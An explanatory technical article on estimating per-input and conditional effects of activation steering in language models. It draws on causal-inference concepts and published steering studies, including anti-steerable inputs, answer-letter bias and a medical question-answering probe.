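# Estimating the effect of activation steering on individual inputs

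## Steering as a treatment, and the quantities to be estimated

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. The model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model is writing. Depending on the vector, the text may be more cheerful or less likely to agree with the user.

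The same steering vector can improve the answer to one prompt and spoil the answer to another. Similarly, a medicine that benefits a population on average might severely harm a subgroup, as Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests*. Statisticians in medicine, economics and marketing call these differences heterogeneous treatment effects, and have developed methods for working out who gains from a treatment and who loses. Those methods apply to steering if we treat the vector as the treatment and each prompt as a patient, though how well they work there is still an open question.

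### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts from contrasting examples. A researcher collects some texts that show a behaviour and some that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other, which tends to cancel random variation within each set and leave what separates the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists both this method and an alternative that uses the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Difference-in-means grew out of Activation Addition, the technique in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023),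 which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, for instance a prompt about hate from one about love. Contrastive Activation Addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), uses hundreds of pairs, which makes the vector less noisy.

To steer, the researcher picks a layer and changes the activation h at that layer:

h becomes h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and it acts as the dose. Setting α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and a negative α shifts them in the opposite direction. Steering does not change the model's weights, and the later layers run as usual on the shifted activations. Researchers usually add the steering vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

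The same steering vector can be a different treatment when it is added at a different layer or at different token positions. Activation Addition acts on the first token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition acts on every position after the user's prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) builds a difference-in-means vector from half of its 100 items and tests it on the other half. It scales the vector to length one and adds it at every position at layer 40, so that the vector can affect the remaining half of the network.

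### Choosing an outcome

An outcome is a number that describes one finished run. The kind that takes the least computation comes directly from the model's own probabilities. One example is the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for two candidate tokens. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures how far steering moves a similar quantity, the gap in average log-likelihood per token between a target answer and a source answer. Other experiments check whether the answer is correct, or use a second language model as a judge. For each of 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scores how strongly each reply expresses the behaviour and averages the scores over the test prompts. People can also rate the text, which costs more.

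*What Does Activation Steering Control?* kept the test item, vector, layer, position and dose fixed and changed only how the answer options were presented. On the NormBank dataset, under all five rearrangements, the effect followed an answer's index in the original format more than it followed the answer's meaning. A large shift in the margin can therefore be a push towards "option B", regardless of its content.

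A second problem is that a vector can produce the target behaviour but ruin performance on the original task. *RealControlBench* (2026) scores the target behaviour separately from the reply's usefulness for the original task, because a high target score alone is not evidence of successful steering. A prompt can gain on one measure and lose on the other, so saying that it "benefits" is meaningless without specifying the outcome.

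### Potential outcomes and three kinds of effect

Once there is an outcome, each prompt has two values of it. Y(1) is the outcome with steering and Y(0) the outcome without. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, since in most studies only one of the pair ever becomes actual. The per-input effect is the difference between them for a single prompt:

per-input effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Where the model samples its text at random, both terms are averages over that randomness.

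The average effect is the mean of these differences over all prompts, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Between the single prompt and the whole population lies the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. It is the average effect among prompts that share the same covariates x, that is, the same features from before any steering, such as topic, length or unsteered activations:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe the average effect and the CATE as the same formula conditioned on different amounts of information. Conditioning on nothing gives the average effect, conditioning on a group label gives that group's average, and conditioning on all the covariates gives the CATE. The CATE is therefore the finest summary of mean effects that the measured covariates can support, but steering may still affect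 prompts with identical covariates differently. Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), writing about clinical trials in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, follow the custom of calling the CATE the "individualized" effect but warn that it is "not truly individual".

To illustrate the differences, suppose a steering vector makes a model less likely to agree with its user, and a judge scores the accuracy of each reply from 0 to 10.

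| Prompt | Topic | User's claim | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics will clear up my flu, right?" | medicine | false | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| "Washing my hands lowers my risk of a cold, right?" | medicine | true | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| "What does insulin do?" | medicine | none | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| "Napoleon was unusually short, wasn't he?" | history | false | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, didn't it?" | history | true | 9 | 4 | −5 |
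| "Who were the Medici?" | history | none | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The vector raises accuracy on two prompts, lowers it on two, and leaves it unchanged on the other two. Both outcome columns add up to 41, so the average effect is zero and does not show these changes.

With topic as the only covariate, the CATE is +1 for medicine and −1 for history. A steering policy (a rule that decides from the covariates which prompts to steer) could use this by steering only the medical prompts. It would still damage the answer about hand-washing, because the CATE of +1 averages effects of +5, −2 and 0. With the truth of the user's claim as the covariate, the CATE is +3.5 for false claims, −3.5 for true ones and zero where the user claims nothing, and no prompt's effect has the opposite sign to its group's CATE. The individual effects are the same as before, but the second covariate separates them better. It is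 also harder to obtain, because someone has to know whether the user is right before the model answers.

When each answer is scored as right or wrong, the average effect of steering equals the share of questions that improve minus the share that get worse, so a published average does not determine either share. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) derived a steering direction from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Correctness differed by 9.1 percentage points between α = −5 and α = +5. Both of these are doses of steering, so the difference is not a comparison with the unsteered model. If each answer counts as right or wrong, 9.1 points is a net change of about 56 questions. Perhaps 56 improved and none got worse, or perhaps 156 improved and 100 got worse.

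### What must hold when each prompt has one outcome

In most data there is no table with both columns. Every unit has either the treated outcome or the untreated one, and the analyst compares different units. Write A = 1 for prompts that received steering and A = 0 for the rest. The hope is that the comparison recovers the CATE:

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, A = 1] − E[Y | X = x, A = 0]

Aguilar and colleagues state the conditions under which this equation is true. In terms of steering they are:

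- Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a steered prompt is the Y(1) that the analyst has in mind, which fails if half of the "steered" runs used α = 2 at layer 15 and the other half α = 8 at layer 20.
- No interference means that steering one prompt leaves the outcomes of the others alone, which fails if the prompts are turns in one conversation and a steered reply becomes part of the next input.
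- No unmeasured confounding means that, among prompts with the same covariates, the choice of which to steer has nothing to do with their potential outcomes, which fails if an operator steers whenever a user seems mistaken and keeps no record of that judgement.
- Overlap means that prompts of every kind have some chance of receiving steering and some chance of not receiving it, which fails if a safety rule steers every medical prompt.

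The chance in the overlap condition is the propensity, e(x), and the condition says that it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The invented table shows how confounding can make steering look harmful even where it helped. Suppose the operator steers only the two prompts with false claims. Their steered scores are 8 and 7, an average of 7.5. The other four prompts, left unsteered, score 9, 8, 9 and 7, an average of 8.25. The naive estimate of the effect of steering is therefore −0.75, although steering improved the two prompts' scores by 5 and 2 points. The operator chose the prompts that the model handled worst without steering, so the difference between the averages reflects their lower unsteered scores as well as the effect of steering.

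Consistency can fail even in language model experiments where the experimenter controls everything. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which researchers edit one detail of a prompt and check whether the answer changes. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gender swap had combined two treatments, a new gender and a new wording, and the new wording could have accounted for nearly all of the effect.

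A steering vector is a better-defined treatment than "the patient's gender", because h + αv specifies the change exactly. But "steering towards honesty" could refer to many different combinations of vector, layer and dose. Any large enough push on the activations may also disturb the output, whatever its direction, so the control equivalent to a paraphrase is a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that in its main experiment the learned direction had a statistically significant effect, while random and orthogonal directions did not. A per-prompt study needs the same control for each prompt, because an answer that flips under any disturbance is little evidence of an effect specific to the vector.

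### Running the same prompt both ways

The analogy with medicine has held so far, including the obstacle that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both the treated and the untreated outcome on the same unit. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, so the child has an end-of-year score for only one of them. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* uses a table of patients, much like the table of prompts above, to show that in practice at least half of the information needed to calculate individual effects is missing.

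With a language model, the experimenter can run the prompt with steering, reset the model's state, and run the same prompt again without steering. This paired run gives both columns of the table, and the per-input effect is the difference between them.

Holland used a light switch to explain when one can observe both potential outcomes of a single unit. Flicking the switch reveals a room both lit and dark, provided two assumptions hold. The untreated outcome must not depend on when it is measured, and the treated outcome must not depend on the unit having gone through the untreated condition first. People rarely satisfy these assumptions. Medicine comes closest with the N-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between a treatment and a comparator over successive periods. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, show that even a randomised N-of-1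 trial needs careful analysis when the first drug's effects carry over into the next period or the illness follows a trend. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) describes carryover as a violation of the no-interference assumption, since a treatment on Monday can alter the outcome on Tuesday.

When a model has frozen weights and starts each run with an empty context, nothing carries over from the first run to the second unless the experimenter puts it there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual output as the one that an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed. Holding those factors fixed is only a thought experiment for a person, but for a model it is mostly a matter of keeping the other settings the same. Confounding and overlap aren't concerns either, because every prompt is run both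 with and without steering, so selection can't distort the comparison.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same conclusion for simulated survey respondents. The treatment is a passage in the prompt about current prices, and the experimenters note that they can always observe the same simulated subject under any treatment state. They add that their analysis need not rely on the potential-outcomes framework. This goes too far, because their individual effect is still one potential outcome minus another, even though neither outcome is missing from the data.

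The "other factors" need to be controlled. *From Behavior to Mechanism* always took the model's most probable next token, so the text involved no randomness and any difference between runs came from α. It also reran every prompt at α = 0 instead of reusing existing responses, because those came from a different serving system that might have drifted from the reference weights. If a model samples its text, one run per condition leaves noise in the difference, which repeated sampling can reduce.

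Experimenters do not always use the pairing in their data. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a two-sample t-test on its 9.1-point difference, which ignores which answers belong to the same question. This mostly loses precision when estimating the average effect, but the pairing is essential for finding out which questions gained.

### Where the second run is out of reach

We can therefore often compute the missing outcome. Statistical methods for estimating treatment effects are needed in the four situations where we can't.

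When the outcome is measured in a person, we cannot observe it both with and without steering under the same conditions. For example, to test whether a steered chatbot changes a user's opinion, we can run the model twice, but the second conversation would be with a user who has already had the first. Simulated users might replace real ones, though individual effects are likely to be harder to estimate this way than average effects. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines the assumptions under which a model's answers can replace human ones when estimating an average effect, and its framework still includes an experimental sample with real human outcomes. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, the simulated answers could match the human survey well in aggregate, but they correlated only weakly with the answers of the individuals being simulated.

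In logs of deployed systems, each request was run only once, either with or without steering, and the log may not record why. An engineer who still has the model can rerun the prompt under the other condition to get the missing text. But if the outcome of interest is a user's thumbs-up or whether the user came back the next day, rerunning the prompt often won't recover it.

Cost can also prevent a team from labelling both the steered and unsteered outputs for a prompt. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues) notes that having people or auxiliary models judge free-form text is expensive and gives only coarse feedback. Cost is a weaker reason for a team starting from scratch, because a fixed number of labels usually gives a more precise average effect when spread over pairs than over separate groups, since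 the two outcomes on one prompt tend to rise and fall together. Labelling one output per prompt makes sense mainly when a large set of such labels already exists and nobody will pay to label the other outputs, or when an expert who has read one version can no longer judge the other without being influenced by the first.

Finally, the effect of steering on a new prompt has to be predicted from the prompt's covariates, and that prediction is an estimate of the CATE. Paired runs on earlier prompts supply the effects to learn from. A system could in principle generate both the steered and unsteered answers to each new prompt, using twice the compute, but it would then have to determine which was better. It usually has no correct answer to compare them with, because that is what the user is asking for.

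Two standard statistical tools for this are the causal forest, which averages many decision trees that look for groups with different effects, and the doubly robust learner, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the propensity. A non-exhaustive search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no published study that fits either tool to per-prompt steering effects. A few works come close. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses steering to write texts for experiments, but the treatment is a trait of the text, not the steering itself. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes combining activation steering with double machine learning, a related family of estimators, but the treatment is again a concept in a text. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) fits a 500-tree causal forest, but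 to data on students who may or may not receive tutoring.

The evidence on whether these estimators suit steering is therefore indirect. Some comes from steering experiments that ran prompts both with and without steering but did not use the estimators. The rest comes from applying the estimators to related problems where the treatment was not a steering vector.

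## Running each prompt with and without steering: forty behaviour datasets

Running a prompt with and without steering measures the effect of steering on that prompt. To find out how the effect varies, an experimenter has to do this for thousands of prompts and look at each effect, not only the average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this on 40 datasets with two chat models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which they describe as the first study to analyse the variation example by example. In many of the datasets, the same steering vector moved some answers in the intended direction and others in the opposite one.

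### From seven doses to one slope

Most of the datasets come from a collection of multiple-choice questions, written by a language model, that test for traits such as a preference for quick rewards. A typical question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. Only one option fits the trait. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build a vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and 50% to test the vector.

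They built the vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition, recording the activations for each training question once with the trait's option filled in as the answer and once with the other option. They added the vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks a letter. The outcome was the logit difference:

m = (score of the option that fits the trait) − (score of the other option)

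Tan and colleagues measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call its slope the steerability. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because stronger steering towards the trait makes the trait's option less likely.

The slope is close to a per-input effect but differs from it in one respect. Because the seven doses are symmetric around zero, the least-squares formula reduces to:

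slope = [0.5 × (m(0.5) − m(−0.5)) + 1 × (m(1) − m(−1)) + 1.5 × (m(1.5) − m(−1.5))] / 7

The unsteered value m(0) has dropped out, so the slope compares steering towards the trait with steering away from it. Someone deciding whether to steer wants to compare steering towards the trait with not steering, and the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose that, on some prompt, a positive dose lowers m by 0.4 per unit and a negative dose lowers it by 2 per unit. The slope is +0.8, so the prompt counts as steerable, even though every positive dose makes the trait's option less likely than it was without steering.

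### Nearly half of the inputs

On every dataset the slopes varied widely and included negative values, and on several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. To check whether they had steered at the wrong layer, Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for the datasets with the worst results. The best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

A share close to half can have two causes. The vector may have nothing to do with the trait, in which case it changes the scores slightly in both directions, much as an arbitrary vector would. Or it may have strong effects that differ in sign. The share alone can't distinguish these cases, but the shape of the distribution can help. Datasets with a high median slope, such as one about accepting a neutral change of goals, tended to have a single peak. Datasets with a low median more often had two clusters on either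 side of it, as in the dataset on quick rewards, and sometimes one whole cluster was negative. Two separate clusters suggest that some feature of the prompts separates those whose scores rise from those whose scores fall.

Steerability also varied between datasets, and in a similar way for both models. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. *What Can We Actually Steer?* likewise found large differences between kinds of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting Llama, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, where prompting scored 89.1.

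However, each behaviour has its own vector, so comparing two behaviours means comparing two treatments. These differences between behaviours are therefore not heterogeneous effects in the sense of the CATE. Deciding which prompts to steer requires knowing how the effects of one vector vary within a dataset.

### The letter of the wanted answer

Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up something other than the trait, so they tested whether steerability depended on whether the trait's option was A or B, and on whether it was "Yes" or "No". Both features often predicted steerability well. The vectors generally worked better when the trait's answer was "Yes", but some datasets were easier to steer towards A and others towards B. The two features explained a large part of the variance between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

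The letter of the wanted answer is an effect modifier, meaning a covariate that changes the size or direction of a treatment's effect. The share of the variance that the letter explains is the share that a CATE with the letter as its only covariate would capture. The evidence for the letter is stronger than for "Yes" and "No" because Tan and colleagues assigned the letters at random, so questions with the wanted answer at A and at B should otherwise be alike. For a given statement, the trait determines whether "Yes" or "No" is the wanted answer, so comparing "Yes" questions with "No" questions may also reflect differences between the statements.

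With this bias, the letter changes how far steering moves the score, so the usual calibration methods for letter preferences don't remove it, as Tan and colleagues point out. The well-known tendency of language models to favour one letter is different, because a fixed preference for B adds the same amount to the steered and unsteered scores and cancels in the difference.

One possible explanation is that the vector has two components. Suppose that one promotes the intended behaviour, adding 1 to the logit difference on every prompt, and the other raises the logit of B relative to A by 1.5. The logit difference then rises by 2.5 when the wanted answer is B and falls by 0.5 when it is A. If each letter is the wanted answer on half of the prompts, the average effect is still +1, but half of the prompts are anti-steerable even though the behavioural component helps them all equally.

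The NormBank test in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* gives direct evidence of such a mixture, because the effect followed the original answer format more than the meaning. NormBank labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The experimenters built the vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then tested the vectors on held-out items under the other five assignments of letters to labels, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

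With the original letters, steering shifted the margin between target and source answers by 4.63. After the letters were reassigned, the shift towards the original letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The experimenters also split each vector in two. The part in the directions to which the letter scores are most sensitive made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, and the remainder kept 1.0%. Removing the letter part did not make the rest follow the meaning any better, so subtraction can't isolate the intended meaning in this vector. Recording the activations before the model had read the answer options reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

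The result does not hold everywhere. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and order of the options, the effect of steering on Qwen2.5-7B followed the options' meaning more than their letters, unlike in the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions to be judged bad, ok or good, the overall effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. A difference in training data also limits how far the explanation applies to the earlier study. The NormBank vectors came from examples with fixed letters, so letter information could easily enter them. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in their training data, which should cancel most of a constant push towards one letter, but they still found the bias. Their vectors may contain some letter information anyway, or the model may respond differently to a purely behavioural push depending on the answer's position.

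The letter of the wanted option is of little use as a covariate for a steering policy, because most real requests have no lettered options and a system that already knew which option was wanted would hardly need steering. The letter still matters because a model of per-input effects fitted to multiple-choice data may mainly learn the answer format.

The effects can also differ between multiple-choice answers and free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reran published vectors on two Llama-2 models and had three judge models score 918 free-text replies. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 but raised the judges' score by 1.11. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple choice but no clear change in the text.

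### Seven vectors for one behaviour

If the problem is the vector, better training examples might help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 of the datasets. They built seven vectors for each behaviour by varying whether the training prompts had the answer already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. They trained each vector on 250 items and evaluated it on 500 others.

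Their measure is the per-input effect, the logit difference at strength 1 minus the logit difference without steering. All seven kinds of training prompt gave a positive average effect across the datasets, and none was clearly best. Steering moved about a third of the test items in the wrong direction, and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

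*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, compared the effects of the seven vectors item by item. The vectors' effects were strongly correlated across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with another. The correlations were much weaker across individual items, and the vector trained on worked examples alone had negative rank correlations with many of the others.

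Steering may have a negative effect on an item with one vector and a positive effect with another vector for the same behaviour, so calling the item anti-steerable makes little sense without specifying the vector. A CATE estimate for one vector may need refitting whenever someone rebuilds the vector, even if the average effect barely changes.

Braun also looked at why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired training examples. When these differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, leaving a short vector that represents few of them. For the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable, more than four times as long. Datasets whose differences agreed more closely in direction had larger effects and fewer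 anti-steerable items. So did datasets whose two sets of activations were more clearly separated, which Braun measured with the discriminability index d′.

Braun sees the answer-format bias as one instance of this broader problem, in which a single direction poorly summarizes many divergent ones. Braun acknowledges in the thesis that the evidence is correlational. It also consists of one number per dataset, so it can indicate that a vector will be unreliable but not which prompts it will harm.

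### When the spread is only noise

The spread in these studies is not due to random sampling, because a logit difference is computed directly from the model's scores, without sampling any tokens. Repeating the run should give the same number. When the outcome is a judgement of sampled text, however, the model may write a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, even if nothing else changes.

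Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, with or without steering. The true per-input effect is then zero for every prompt. An experimenter runs each prompt once with steering and once without, using independent random draws. Four results are equally likely: both answers are right, both are wrong, only the steered one is right, or only the unsteered one is right. Steering therefore appears to help 25% of prompts and harm another 25%.

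In general, the variance of the measured effects has two parts. With r independent draws per condition, and writing s₁² and s₀² for the variance of a single steered and a single unsteered outcome on a given prompt:

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + average of (s₁² + s₀²) / r

In the example, each outcome has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between one draw with steering and one without has a variance of 0.5, all of it noise. Only variance in the true effects is heterogeneity. No method, including a causal forest, can predict the noise from the covariates, and one that appears to has overfitted.

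### Repeated draws

Running each prompt several times per condition and comparing the averages reduces this noise and estimates the per-input effect defined earlier. In the example, ten draws per condition reduce the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.05, and a hundred reduce it to 0.005. The typical error of a measured effect is about 22 percentage points with ten draws and 7 with a hundred, which is still large if steering changes most success rates by only a few points.

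When the true effect is zero, more draws make the errors smaller but don't make the sign of the estimated effect more trustworthy. With one draw per condition, half of the prompts are ties. With ten, only about 18% are ties, and steering appears to help 41% of prompts and harm 41%. With a hundred, the last two figures rise to about 47% each. A count of "harmed" prompts can therefore grow as the measurement improves, so it should come with the effect sizes and their uncertainty.

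The repeated draws can also be used to estimate the variance of the true effects. One way is to split each prompt's draws into two batches and calculate the effect separately in each. Because the noise in the two batches is independent, the covariance between the two sets of effects across prompts estimates this variance. In the example, it would be close to zero. The split also helps avoid mistaking chance gains for real ones, since the prompts with the largest gains in the first batch would show no gain on average in the second.

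### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, the method in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, always takes the most probable token, so one run per condition is enough.

Greedy decoding measures the effect on one particular text, which can differ greatly from the average effect over sampled texts. Suppose a model can answer a question with only two words, one right and one wrong. If steering raises the chance of the right word from 0.49 to 0.51, greedy decoding switches from wrong to right, so the measured effect is 1, although the average effect is 0.02. If steering instead raises the chance from 0.51 to 0.95, greedy decoding gives the right word both times, so the measured effect is 0, although the average effect is 0.44. Greedy decoding is the right choice when the deployed system will also use it. For a system that samples, it can exaggerate the effect on prompts where the top answers are almost equally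 likely and hide large changes on other prompts.

For one-word answers, it is simpler to read the answer's probability from the model with and without steering and take the difference. This gives the average effect exactly, without sampling.

### Shared random seeds

A third approach keeps the sampling but gives both runs the same luck. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of drawing a token that separates the model's scores from the randomness. The sampler draws a random number g for each token in the vocabulary, from a bell-like curve with a longer right tail called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

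next token = the token with the largest (logit + g)

This gives each token exactly its usual probability, but the random numbers are now a separate list that an experimenter can record and reuse. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) produces altered versions of student writing this way. It keeps the noise values from the original text, changes the model's input, and applies the same noise to the new scores. For steering, the experimenter would reuse the noise with the steering vector added.

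If steering changes nothing, both runs have the same scores and the same noise, so they produce the same text. The shares of prompts that appeared to gain and to lose, 25% each, both fall to zero. If steering changes the scores, the sampler tends to keep its original choice unless the change favours another token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this property counterfactual stability.

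Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out the consequences for comparing two models. The two models can be a steered model and its unsteered original, since these share a vocabulary. For questions with two possible one-token answers, their formulas give the following results for a single pair of runs.

| Chance of the right answer, unsteered → steered | Average effect | Independent draws: appear helped / harmed | Shared noise: appear helped / harmed |
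|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 25% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.5 → 0.7 | +0.2 | 35% / 15% | 20% / 0% |
| 0.1 → 0.9 | +0.8 | 81% / 1% | 80% / 0% |

In each row, the share helped minus the share harmed equals the average effect under both methods. Sharing the noise therefore estimates the same per-input effect, usually with less variance. In the second row, it reduces the variance of a single difference from 0.46 to 0.16, so about a third as many draws give the same precision. In experiments with Llama models on multiple-choice questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples with shared noise when the two models were very similar, but almost as many samples as without it when the models were very different. Sharing the noise should therefore help more with mild steering than with strong steering, though they did not test steering.

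The method takes almost no extra work. PyTorch's default sampler already works this way, so the experimenter only has to set the same random seed for both runs.

The shares in the last column need more careful interpretation than the average effect because they depend on how the experimenter pairs runs with and without steering. In the first row, the experimenter could instead use a sampler that succeeds without steering exactly when it fails with steering. Each condition would still succeed half of the time, but steering would appear to help 50% of runs and harm 50%. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two samplers can produce the same distribution of texts in each condition and still differ in what a particular text would have been under the other condition. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it has long been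 used in models of human choice, and they treat it as one natural option among several.

So the way the sampler pairs runs affects the share of *runs* that steering harms, but not the share of *prompts* with a negative average effect. (Where such pairing is impossible, as with people, the data can only bound the share harmed.) The pairing can also affect which system looks best. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place on average win rate with independent draws, but the original ranked first alone with shared noise. The same problem could arise when choosing between several steering vectors by their win rates.

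Ravfogel and colleagues applied the technique to steered models. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia, inferred noise values that could have produced each continuation, and reused those values to generate text with an intervention in place. Because the noise is inferred from finished text, the method can also be used when nobody saved the seed. The interventions included steering for honesty and for gender, which should matter little for a random encyclopaedia sentence. The continuations still changed considerably, partly because one different token alters the context for all the later ones, and small differences accumulate quickly.

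For long answers, this accumulation also weakens the benefit of sharing the noise, because once the two texts diverge, the noise no longer applies to the same choices. A practical design for free text therefore combines shared noise with repetition. With twenty seeds, for example, the experimenter runs the prompt on each seed once with steering and once without, then averages the twenty differences to estimate the effect of steering on that prompt. The variance of those differences, divided by twenty, estimates the noise remaining in that average.

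## Predicted failure and predicted benefit: steering in medical question answering

Running every prompt repeatedly with and without steering takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to predict which answers will be wrong and steer only those, and some steering methods set their thresholds on predicted error in this way. A failure predictor needs no steered runs because it is trained on the unsteered model's right and wrong answers. However, this approach assumes that steering helps most on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a signal of failure in a model's activations on medical exam questions, but no steering vector that reliably corrected the failures.

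### Overthinking and the probe that detects it

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of 10,178 questions from the MedQA dataset ten times at a fairly high sampling temperature (0.8). If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled any wrong response longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". More than 99% of wrong responses were that long, so in practice an overthinking failure is a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. These failures made up 31% of all wrong responses.

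Liu uses a linear probe on the activations at the last token of a finished response to distinguish overthinking from other failures. Its accuracy was 71.6%, but a classifier that never predicted overthinking would have scored 66.7%. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other failures but only 34% of the overthinking ones, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) was 62.3%. Chance is 50%, so the signal is statistically reliable but weak. The paper's abstract mislabels the 71.6% as balanced accuracy.

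Balanced accuracy fell to 54.4% when Liu trained the probe on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A steering policy that relied on the more accurate probe would have to let the model answer first and then decide whether to steer a second attempt.

### Baseline risk and treatment effect

Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The baseline risk of an input is its chance of failing without steering:

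r(x) = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = x)

The benefit is the CATE, τ(x), which combines the failures that steering corrects with the right answers that it spoils:

τ(x) = r(x) × c(x) − (1 − r(x)) × d(x)

Here c(x) is the share of wrong answers that become right, and d(x) is the share of right answers that become wrong. The baseline risk is the same for every steering vector, while c and d depend on the vector. If c and d were the same for every input, the benefit would rise steadily with the risk, and a failure predictor would rank the inputs correctly. The shortcut stops working if c falls as the risk rises, for instance because the model gets the hardest questions wrong when it lacks a fact that no vector can supply.

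Here is an invented example with 100 questions of each kind:

| Kind of question | Wrong without steering | Corrected | Spoiled | Baseline risk | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10 | 5 | 3 | 10% | +2 points |
| Half known | 40 | 22 | 4 | 40% | +18 points |
| Unknown | 90 | 3 | 4 | 90% | −1 point |

Steering the 100 riskiest questions loses one right answer, while steering the half-known ones gains 18.

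The questions a model is most likely to get wrong can gain little from steering, even if the vector has the same effect on every prompt's scores. A fixed increase in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Suppose the vector raises the log-odds of the right answer by 0.5 on every question. A 50% chance of a right answer rises to 62%, but a 5% chance rises only to 8%, and a 95% chance only to 97%.

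Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar pattern in people. In a randomised trial with 25,167 students, reminders raised the share who renewed their financial aid on time from 37% to 43%. Reminding only the half of students least likely to renew would have achieved less than a third of that gain, which is worse than choosing half at random. Choosing the half with a causal forest would have achieved about 68% of the gain. The researchers' preferred policy, which put students with intermediate chances of renewing first, would have achieved about 75%.

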